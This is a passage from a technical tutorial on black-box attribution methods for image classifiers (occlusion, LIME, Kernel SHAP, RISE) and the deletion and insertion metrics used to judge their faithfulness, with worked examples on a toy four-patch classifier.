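# Black-box attribution for image classifiers: speed, faithfulness and the metrics that compare methods

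## What a black-box attribution is and what it costs

A black-box attribution method explains one prediction of an image classifier without looking inside the classifier. It hides parts of the image, runs the classifier again on what remains, and scores each part by how the output changed. The resulting attribution map gives every pixel or region a score for how much it mattered to the prediction, and is usually shown as a heat map over the image. Often only the order of the scores matters, and the map is then used as a ranking of regions from most to least important.

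Black-box attribution treats the classifier as a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each class ("cow", "goldfinch"). An explanation concerns one class, usually the most probable, and f(x) is the probability of that class for image x. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) open *RISE*, which introduced one of the standard black-box methods, with a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image network, also found a cow. Their map placed the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep. They suspect that the training data held few black sheep, but the map can't confirm this because it shows only where the evidence is.

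### With and without access to the model

White-box methods use the model's internal weights, activations or gradients. The gradients measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Grad-CAM, the best-known white-box method, multiplies each feature map in a late layer by the average gradient of the class score for that map and adds up the results, using one backward pass through the network. Integrated Gradients accumulates each pixel's gradient along a straight line from a blank reference image to the real one.

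Someone who holds the model can use either, but many users don't hold it. According to Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) in *Making Sense of Dependence*, some of the most common situations in practice involve models that a third party offers through an API or that run on specialised hardware. The user can only send an image and read the answer. Petsiuk and colleagues add that a method that needs only inputs and outputs works on any architecture without a new implementation for each, which helps even people with full access.

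Some methods hide regions of an image but use gradients to decide which ones to hide, so they are not fully black-box. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) suggests calling these methods "grey-box", because a proprietary model may not expose its gradient. Under the strict standard in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025), a black-box method uses no gradients and no knowledge of the model's architecture or internals, and it does not assume that the model behaves in some convenient way.

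### Masks, baselines and the price of a query

To hide part of an image one has to put something in its place. A mask m is a pattern that marks each region with 1 (keep) or 0 (hide). A baseline b is whatever fills the hidden regions: black, gray, a blurred copy of the image, noise, even another photograph. The image that the classifier receives is

m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. One evaluation of f on one such image is a query, or forward pass, and queries are the usual unit of cost.

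Grouping pixels into regions reduces the number of possible masks. A standard 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and masking them independently would allow 2^50,176 patterns. Researchers therefore often divide the image into a coarse grid, commonly 7 by 7, so that each region is 32 by 32 pixels. That still leaves 2^49 masks, about 563 trillion. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all on a single image would take about 17,800 years. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial labelling service, charges $0.001 per image for the first million images, and at that rate the queries would cost about $563 billion.

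Without assumptions about f, no search can guarantee the same answer as trying every mask, because any mask it skips may have a surprising output. Even full knowledge of the network does not remove the difficulty. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) studies the related problem of finding the smallest set of features that keeps the prediction when a baseline replaces all the others. It proves that this problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Getting within a useful factor of the smallest set is also hard in general. These are worst-case results, and an ordinary photograph may be much easier, but they explain why practical methods sample masks or search greedily and accept an approximation.

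Kelly and Chockler show that real image classifiers are not monotonic, which means that uncovering more of an image can undo a correct classification. The search would be much easier if it could not. In one example, they found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 classified as "ladybug". When they uncovered a few more pixels of the same photograph, the class changed to "eft", a young newt. ResNet50 classified the whole photograph as "ladybug" again.

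So a method can use only a tiny sample. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 queries per map for VGG16, an older network, and 8,000 for ResNet50. At the commercial prices above, 8,000 queries cost $8, while the prediction they explain costs a tenth of a cent. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) describes black-box attribution as trading model access for repeated queries, and notes that methods which train a separate network to produce the maps have to solve a training problem instead.

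After sampling, a method still has to reduce its table of masks and outputs to a map of 49 numbers. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reviewed 26 methods that work by removing features and found that three choices define each one: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to summarise each feature's influence. A bigger query budget gives a better estimate of the chosen summary, but it doesn't help decide which summary to use.

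### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Suppose a classifier has learned to label any image with enough green pasture "cow", and it correctly labels a photograph of a cow in a field. One attribution map highlights the animal, and another highlights the grass. Most people would prefer the first map, but it is wrong about this classifier because the label depends on the grass.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on language models, distinguishes two properties of explanations that also apply to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness, which work on images often calls fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The map of the animal is plausible, but anyone about to use the classifier on beach photographs needs the map of the grass, which is faithful.

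The example has some basis in fact. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) sent photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. Clarifai gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture, but did not include it in the top five labels for cows on a beach. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fifth label on one of the beach pictures still scored 0.97, and "cow" may have scored just below that.

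Their main experiment is more solid. They trained a classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras and tested it at camera sites from the training set and at new ones. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, the rates fell to 8% and 20%. This is consistent with scenery misleading the classifier, but the error still more than doubled at new sites, so background cannot be the whole explanation. Error rates also don't show which pixels drove the classifier's answer on a particular picture, which is what an attribution map is for.

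So asking people which map looks right does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to the common shortcut of checking whether the map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, the box test penalises a map that correctly marks the road. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and claims that the implausible explanations are the really useful ones. This is too strong, because a bad method also produces implausible maps, and people cannot tell the two cases apart by looking at the map.

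Researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, because nobody can observe a network's reasons and compare the map with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxy measures rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. For images, the usual proxies are the deletion and insertion scores, which track the class probability as regions are removed or added in the order the map ranks them. Because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg also advise asking how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property.

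### A classifier with four patches

Real networks make it hard to see where a method goes wrong, because nobody knows the right answer. It helps to have a classifier small enough to write down. Let an image consist of four patches, A, B, C and D, each equal to 1 if visible and 0 if hidden, and let the probability of the class be

f = 0.1 + 0.6 max(A, B) + 0.2 C

One can picture A and B as the head and the flank of a cow, C as grass and D as sky. Either part of the animal is enough to add 0.6, and the second part adds nothing once the first is there. Grass adds 0.2. Sky does nothing. Four patches allow only 2^4 = 16 masks, and since D never matters, eight numbers cover them all:

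| Visible parts of the animal | C hidden | C visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A only | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The whole image scores 0.9. Hiding either A or B alone leaves the score at 0.9, but hiding both lowers it to 0.3. One can say that A is unimportant because the score doesn't change without it, or that A and B are the most important patches because together they supply 0.6 of the 0.9. Both statements are true of the formula, so the ranking is open to argument even though all 16 outputs are known. D clearly belongs at the bottom. C deserves some credit, though someone who expects a cow detector to rely only on the cow might prefer a map that leaves C out.

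*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Redundancy like that of A and B is common in real classifiers. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images, into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They searched for minimal regions that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence when everything else was hidden. On the four-patch classifier, that threshold would be 0.81, and two regions reach it, A with C and B with C. Their widest search found two or more such regions in about 18% of the images if the regions could share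 no patch, and in about 31% if they could share one.

Chockler and colleagues later ran that search program on ResNet50 with 3,923 ImageNet photographs and found several non-overlapping regions in 30% of them. Their own program, which is not tied to a grid, found several in 48%. The figure depends on the network and on how thorough the search is. Since neither search is exhaustive, an image with one known region may well have another.

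The four-patch classifier is easier to explain than a real one for two reasons. It is monotonic, so uncovering a patch never lowers the output. Hiding a patch also does nothing except remove it, whereas a real network responds to the black square or blur used to hide part of a photograph.

### Two questions

Most research on these methods is about how many queries it takes to get a good map and how to tell whether a map is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) repeats the usual summary of the field, that methods based on hiding regions are generally faithful but slow, while gradient methods are fast but less faithful. The paper also calls the verification of attribution maps an open question. It says that researchers often assess faithfulness with deletion and insertion curves, so "faithful" in that summary may mean little more than a good score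 on those curves. A claim that a method produces an equally good map from a tenth of the queries is therefore only as reliable as the score used to compare the maps.

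## Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE, 2013 to 2018

Much of the later work on black-box attribution builds on four methods from 2013 to 2018, which differ in the masks they try and in how they turn the outputs into scores. In the classification by Covert and colleagues, occlusion removes one region at a time, LIME fits an additive model, Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, and RISE averages the output over the masks that include a region. These ways of summarizing the outputs give different scores for the four-patch classifier.

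### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image network locates the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. They slid a gray square over the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Low values on the resulting map mark the regions the prediction depends on. In one example, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The most probable class, which they also recorded at each position, changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but left a ball in view.

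The usual form of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Query the whole image to get f(x).
2. Cover one window with the baseline and query again.
3. Score the window by the drop, f(x) minus the new output.
4. Move the window by a fixed step and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the window with random pixel values instead of gray.

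The number of queries depends on the step. For their occlusion comparison, Petsiuk and colleagues used a window of 64 by 64 pixels and a step of 8 pixels. If the window stays inside a 224 by 224 image, it has 21 positions in each direction, which requires 441 queries plus one for the unoccluded image. A 7 by 7 grid without overlap needs only 50. A larger window gives a less detailed map, as Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) note in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, citing earlier tests by Ancona and colleagues.

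Occlusion queries the four-patch classifier five times. Only hiding C changes the output, from 0.9 to 0.7, so the scores for A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0. The map therefore highlights the grass and scores the cow at zero, the same as the sky. Each score is correct as the effect of hiding one patch, but the method never hides the head and flank at the same time, so it doesn't measure the 0.6 that they supply together.

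A window large enough to cover both A and B would show the drop of 0.6. This works if the two patches are next to each other, like the head and flank of one cow, but for two cows at opposite edges of a field, the window would have to cover most of the picture.

### LIME

A method has to hide several regions at once to find redundant ones. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) did this with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A complicated function may behave simply near one input, so LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the image and uses that model's coefficients as the attribution map.

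LIME doesn't use a grid. It first divides the image into superpixels, which *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) defines as contiguous patches of similar colour or brightness. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and looks for clusters. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose at random how many superpixels to keep, then which ones. Gray out the others.
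2. Query the classifier on this image and record the output.
3. Give the sample a weight that falls with its distance D from the original image, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where the width σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. After N samples, fit g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if not. The fit minimises the weighted sum of π · (f − g)² over all samples.

To keep the explanation short, LIME gives at most K superpixels a nonzero coefficient. It picks them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for their image examples.

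*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples, so a map takes about 1,000 queries. Running the classifier takes up almost all of the time. Using 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image network, took around ten minutes.

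The four-patch classifier shows how much the weights in step 3 can change LIME's coefficients. Suppose LIME uses each of the 16 masks once and does not limit the number of coefficients. If the squared distance is the number of hidden patches, each extra hidden patch multiplies a mask's weight by w = exp(−1/σ²). The fit then gives patches A and B coefficients of 0.6w/(1 + w) each, while C gets 0.2 and D gets 0 for any w.

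With w = 1, all masks count equally, and the head and the flank score 0.3 each, ahead of the grass. With w = 1/2, all three tie at 0.2. With w = 1/4, the head and the flank fall to 0.12 and the grass ranks first. As w approaches 0, only masks that hide a single patch count, and the scores approach those of occlusion. The user can therefore reverse the ranking by changing a width that is independent of the classifier.

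The linear model also describes this classifier poorly. With equal weights, it misses all 16 outputs by 0.15 and predicts a probability of 1.05 for the whole image. No choice of coefficients can fit all 16 outputs exactly, because a sum cannot express "either A or B is enough". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest reporting the error of the fit along with the map. This is sensible because calculating the error needs no further queries.

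### Shapley values and Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were heuristic. They based a principled replacement on a rule from cooperative game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the regions are the players and the output f is the payoff.

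Imagine uncovering the regions one at a time, starting from a fully hidden image. Each region gets credit for the change in output at the moment it appears. That change depends on what is already visible, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. For M regions, the value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of regions that do not contain i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the output when only S is visible. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

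On the four-patch classifier, A appears before B in half of the orders and adds 0.6. In the other half, B is already there and A adds nothing. A and B therefore each have a Shapley value of 0.3. Grass always adds 0.2 and sky always adds 0. The four values add up to 0.8, which equals the difference between the scores for the whole image (0.9) and the fully hidden one (0.1), whereas the occlusion scores add up to only 0.2.

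Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property and two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that a region's score does not fall if the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is visible. The proof is a strong reason to use Shapley values for anyone who wants all three properties. Someone who only needs a ranking of regions may not care whether the scores add up to the output, and so has little reason to choose Shapley values because of the theorem.

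Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide credit in small stories. In one, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earn $5, which is $1 for each question the best scorer got right. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing. Removing one man at a time, as occlusion would, credits the first with $1 and the second with nothing. The participants' answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the values from LIME or DeepLIFT, a white-box method. Because the participants knew the whole rule, this is a fairer test than asking people whether a heat map of an unknown network looks right, but it still measures people's sense of a fair division.

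The exact calculation needs the output for all 2^M masks. A simple approximation is to draw a few random orders and average over those. One order of 49 regions takes 50 queries and gives a single, noisy contribution for each region. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression instead, with a different weight for each mask. If k of the M regions are visible, the weight is

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

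where C(M, k) is the number of masks that show exactly k regions. With these weights, and without LIME's limit on the number of coefficients, the coefficients of the best linear fit are exactly the Shapley values. For four patches, masks with one or three visible patches weigh 1/4 and masks with two weigh 1/8. The formula gives infinite weight to the fully hidden and the fully visible image, which means that the fit has to match those two outputs exactly. The regression then returns 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.

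With 49 regions, Kernel SHAP has to sample masks. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes drawing them by coin flips and applying the weights afterwards. This is correct in the limit of many samples but unworkable in practice, because coin flips almost always leave between 14 and 35 regions visible, while the heaviest weights belong to masks that show or hide just one. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe the better procedure of drawing masks in proportion to their weights. About 23% of the masks then show a single region or all but one.

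*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared regression with averaging over feature orders on two decision trees, one using ten features and the other using 3 out of 100. Regression was much more accurate for the same number of evaluations, but it still takes a lot of computation for images. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, whose images are very small.

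The original method also gave no guidance on how many samples to use. Covert and Lee showed that the variance of a closely related estimator falls in proportion to 1/n for n samples, so halving the error takes four times the queries. They ran Kernel SHAP 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that nearly all of the error was sampling noise rather than bias. They reduced the noise by pairing each mask with its opposite. If one mask shows regions A and C, the next shows B and D, so every region is visible exactly once in each pair.

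LIME covers a hidden region with a gray patch, whereas Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average output over everything the hidden regions could contain, given what is visible. Since a classifier can't process a missing region and nobody has that distribution, they make simplifying assumptions. Under the strongest of these, they replace each hidden value with its average, which is a fixed baseline like LIME's gray patch.

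### RISE

The name stands for randomized input sampling for explanation. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid both superpixels and regression. They define the importance of pixel i as the average output over random masks that leave it visible:

S(i) = E[ f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1 ]

The reasoning is that if the classifier tends to give high scores when a pixel is visible, the pixel probably matters. To estimate the average from a sample, they first write it as a sum over all masks:

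S(i) = Σ_m f(x ⊙ m) · P(m | mᵢ = 1)

A mask that hides pixel i has probability 0 under this condition, and a mask that shows it has probability P(m) / P(mᵢ = 1). Multiplying by mᵢ covers both cases:

S(i) = (1 / P(mᵢ = 1)) · Σ_m f(x ⊙ m) · mᵢ · P(m)

If p is the probability that a mask shows the pixel, drawing N masks at random gives the Monte Carlo estimate

S(i) ≈ (1 / (p · N)) · Σₙ f(x ⊙ mₙ) · mₙ,ᵢ

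The map is a sum of masks, each multiplied by the class probability the model gave the image under that mask. No query depends on another's result, so a computer with enough memory can run them in large batches.

Petsiuk and colleagues generate each mask for a 224 by 224 image in three steps:

1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, each cell being 1 with probability 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells into each other.
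3. Cut out a 224 by 224 piece, shifted at random by up to 32 pixels (one cell) in each direction.

RISE uses a small grid to limit the number of possible masks and to prevent adversarial effects, in which slight changes to pixels cause large changes in the output. The interpolation avoids sharp edges and gives mask values from 0 to 1, so RISE dims much of the image instead of hiding it completely. The random shift puts the cell borders in different places in each mask, so the final map is smoother than a 7 by 7 grid.

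Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of RISE masks empirically, 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and give no further explanation. RISE did better than occlusion and LIME on the deletion and insertion scores introduced in the same paper, but LIME had only 1,000 samples and occlusion a few hundred windows. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute LIME's weaker maps to superpixels, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of superpixels from that of fewer queries.

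For the four-patch classifier, suppose each patch is visible with probability 0.5. When A is visible, the animal always contributes 0.6 and the grass contributes 0.1 on average, so A scores 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8, and B scores the same. When C is visible, some part of the animal is visible in three quarters of the masks, so C scores 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.75. D scores 0.1 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.65.

The order is the same as for Shapley values, but sky scores 0.65, the average output over all masks, even though it has no effect on the output. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) relates RISE to the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, which is the average output with a region visible minus the average with it hidden. RISE uses only the first average. The Banzhaf values here are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and each RISE score is 0.65 plus half the Banzhaf value. If the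 mask generator treats all regions alike and independently, leaving out the subtraction doesn't change the ranking. It can mislead anyone who reads a RISE score as an amount of evidence, because a high score may only mean that the classifier stays confident when half the image is missing.

### Why RISE maps are noisy

The constant also makes the map noisier. RISE adds up the outputs from the masks that show a region and divides by pN, the expected number of such masks, but the actual number varies. With 100 masks and p = 0.5, the sky is visible in 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If it is visible in 55, its score is about 10% too high, even though the sky has no effect on the output.

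Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the output over the masks that show a region. The variance of its RISE score is

(1/N) · [ σ²/p + μ²(1 − p)/p ]

The first term comes from variation in the output and the second from variation in how often the region appears. For D, μ is 0.65 and σ² is 0.0775. With 100 masks, the two terms are 0.00155 and 0.004225, and the standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.076. A plain average, which divides by the actual number of masks that show D, removes the second term and has a standard error of about 0.039. RISE's formula needs 3.7 times as many masks to reach the same precision.

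An error this large can change the ranking. Grass should score 0.1 higher than sky, but with 100 masks the standard error of the difference is also about 0.1, so sky scores higher in roughly one run in six. With plain averages this happens in fewer than one run in a hundred. With 4,000 masks, both methods rank the four patches reliably, but a photograph has 49 cells, and cells next to each other in the ranking can have much closer scores.

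An extreme case is a classifier that returns 0.9 for every image. Its true map is flat, and plain averages produce a flat map. RISE's formula gives each region a slightly different score that depends only on how often the random masks left it visible. Once the software stretches these scores over the full colour range, the result looks like a heat map.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, lists the unbiased estimate among RISE's strengths. Unbiased errors cancel over many repeated runs, but this is little help to someone who makes only one map. Petsiuk and colleagues showed failures in which the map marks important pixels but also background noise. They attributed the noise to the limited number of masks, especially in images with objects of varying sizes, and left smarter sampling to future work. The Sobol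 and HSIC methods of 2021 and 2022 took up that problem.

Measurements on real networks differ on how much noise remains. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE on ResNet50 three times for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 masks per run, about four times the published number. By their criterion, the maps converged for only 389 photographs. The exact figure means little because they set the cut-off at the most common distance between runs, so a large share of the photographs was bound to fail.

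In the master's thesis *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) reports almost the opposite. With the published settings and 50,000 photographs, maps from separate runs had an average structural similarity of 0.9996, where 1 means identical. This may overstate the agreement between runs, because if the similarity is between raw maps, much of it could come from the constant that all RISE scores share.

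The constant does not affect the correlation between maps, which *GeoXplain* (2026) measured for RISE on weather models. The average correlation between independent runs was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. These figures fit a noise variance inversely proportional to the number of masks, which would give a correlation of about 0.94 at 8,000 masks. The test covered only nine cases and no image classifiers, but it suggests that a map from a few hundred masks is mostly noise and that the published mask counts are not excessive.

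The keep probability p also matters, and agreement between runs is a poor guide to choosing it. Sakowicz found that maps converge faster when more of the image stays visible. At p = 1 the map converges after a single mask but contains no information. For one goldfish photograph, Brunke and colleagues found that the maps converged at p = 0.1 but not at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. *FreqRISE* (2024), which adapts the method to sound and other time series, says that there is no principled way to choose the grid, the keep probability or the number of masks. It cites a theoretical result that 3,000 masks should give a low error, but its own recordings of spoken digits needed 10,000.

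### What superpixels and grids assume about the image

LIME gives one coefficient to each superpixel, so it assumes that whatever the classifier responds to has the outline of a patch of similar colour. That is reasonable for a white dog on a lawn. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists cases where this assumption fails, such as partly covered objects, noisy images and the stripes of a zebra, which a colour-based algorithm cuts into separate pieces. It lets the user draw the superpixels by hand instead. This helps a doctor who wants to ask about a particular lesion, but the map can only distinguish regions that the doctor thought of.

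The choice of segmentation algorithm also changes the explanation. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared quickshift with three alternatives on biological images and found all three more suitable. The best one cut the images into small, evenly sized pieces, much like a grid. According to the paper, this may work less well where the important features are large and uneven.

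Dividing an image into a grid ignores its content and assumes that the evidence is roughly the size of a cell or larger, and that the position of the borders matters little. Sakowicz shows that the position can matter, using a photograph of several goldfish and cells of adjustable shape. When each fish had its own cell, the map ranked the fish by how confidently the classifier recognised them. Adding a border through the top-ranked fish made the second-ranked fish rank highest, because the masks now often left only half of the other fish visible. RISE's random shifts reduce this effect, since a border that cuts a fish in one mask misses it in another.

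Smaller cells make the map noisier, even though they allow finer detail. Sakowicz found that maps from grids finer than 12 by 12 stay noisy unless RISE uses more than 10,000 masks. A small cell is also less likely to contain a whole feature, and random masks seldom show all of its pieces together. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extended RISE to networks that draw boxes around objects and had the same problem. With 5,000 masks, 30 by 30 grids produced more speckled maps than 16 by 16 grids. Coarse grids waste queries when the keep probability is low. On a 4 by 4 grid with p = 0.125, about one mask in nine hides the whole image.

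*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested finer grids on photographs of manufactured products, where the defects can be much smaller than a cell. RISE's deletion score was worse with a 16 by 16 grid than with an 8 by 8 grid on all four networks, and with a 32 by 32 grid it improved on only one. The paper concludes that coarse cells alone do not explain RISE's poor results. But it used 200 images for the coarse grid and 50 for the finer ones. It also did not test whether more masks would help, so the finer grids may have had too few masks.

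Some classifier behaviour cannot be explained by dividing an image into regions. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so hiding parts of it is not a useful test of the tone's effect, but a heat map would still mark some regions as more important than others.

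## How deletion and insertion scores came to measure faithfulness, 2015 to 2018

The deletion and insertion scores, on which RISE did better than occlusion and LIME, are based on an older idea. If an attribution map correctly ranks the parts of an image by importance, corrupting them in that order should quickly lower the classifier's score for the predicted class. Researchers first tried this on handwritten digits.

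### Pixel flipping

The test comes from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015), which introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a white-box method that passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. Bach and colleagues checked LRP's maps on MNIST digits, where nearly every pixel is either black (1) or white (−1), so they could "flip" a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. They flipped pixels in the order of their scores and recorded the network's average prediction for the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set.

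When Bach and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the prediction for the correct digit fell sharply, but it fell only slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. The scores therefore separated the pixels that mattered to the network from those that didn't. They called the analysis semi-quantitative and acknowledged that digits favour their method a little, since networks learn the task well and may solve it much as people do.

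They had considered checking whether the map marks the digit's ink but rejected the idea. LRP also gave high scores to some blank pixels, such as the gap at the top of a 4, which distinguishes it from a 9. When they flipped only the high-scoring blank pixels, the prediction again fell quickly, and threes turned into eights. A comparison with the digit's outline would have counted those pixels as errors.

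A pixel in a colour photograph has no obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues warned that a gray box may hide a flower well but would not hide a gray road or the fur of a koala. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs by changing whole regions instead of single pixels. As far as they knew, nobody had yet asked how to evaluate heat maps objectively. On three large collections of photographs, LRP did better than a plain gradient map and the deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus. Bach was a co-author, so LRP won a test that one of its own developers had helped design, as RISE would three years later.

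*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) writes the procedure out as a formula. Let x₍ᵢ₎ be the image after i steps of removal, most relevant regions first. The quality of the map is the mean fall in the output over I steps:

A = (1/I) · Σᵢ [ f(x) − f(x₍ᵢ₎) ]

Higher values of A are better. The paper also explains why no way of filling the removed regions is neutral. A blurred region may look like sky, water or cloth, and so add evidence for an aeroplane, a boat or a person. Random colours create sharp edges, which can affect classes with pronounced edges.

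In its own tests, the paper avoided the problem by altering image descriptors instead of pixels. Its classifier, an older type, summarises each photograph as about 69,000 small local descriptors. The paper replaced the top-ranked descriptors with random draws from a statistical model of typical ones. This requires access to the classifier's internals, so it doesn't help with a black box.

### The deletion and insertion algorithms

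Petsiuk and colleagues turned the removal test into two scores between 0 and 1. They compute the deletion score as follows:

1. Query the original image and record the probability of the class.
2. Set the N highest-ranked pixels that remain to a constant value.
3. Query the classifier again and record the probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no original pixel is left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

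A small area means the probability fell early, so a lower deletion score is better. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores N original pixels at a time, again in ranked order. A higher insertion score is better because it means the probability rose early. Either area can be read as the average probability across the steps.

The paper does not specify the step size N. If N is 224 pixels, each curve for a 224 by 224 image takes 224 steps and 225 queries, so computing both scores for one map takes 450 queries. That is far fewer than the 8,000 queries needed to make the map, but a gradient map takes far less computation to make than to score.

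Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant fill for deletion. On a constant canvas, the shape of the inserted region can itself become evidence. In their example, a classifier may take an oval piece of a photograph for a balloon. This happens less on a blurred canvas because it has no sharp edges and little detail. Blurring doesn't work for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse colours that remain.

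These reasons don't fully justify the choice of fill. The balloon argument applies equally to deletion, where a patch of constant colour can also have a suggestive outline. Petsiuk and colleagues also mention that the blurred canvas gives higher scores for all methods, and that deletion aims to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. A fill that produces better scores doesn't necessarily measure faithfulness better, and later tests found that the scores depend on the baseline.

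Even the word "constant" is ambiguous, because the algorithm sets pixels to 0 while the text describes a constant gray level. A pixel set to 0 is black in the raw image. If the software first subtracts the training set's average colour, as many programs do, 0 represents that average, which is close to gray.

### Two best orders for four patches

The four-patch classifier, f = 0.1 + 0.6 max(A, B) + 0.2 C, is small enough that both scores can be calculated by hand. Patches A and B show two parts of a cow, C shows grass and D shows sky. Each score is the area under a curve. With straight lines between the points (the trapezoid rule), that area is half the first value, plus the three middle values, plus half the last, all divided by 4.

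| Patches removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Deletion, order A, C, B, D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, order A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, order A, C, B, D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

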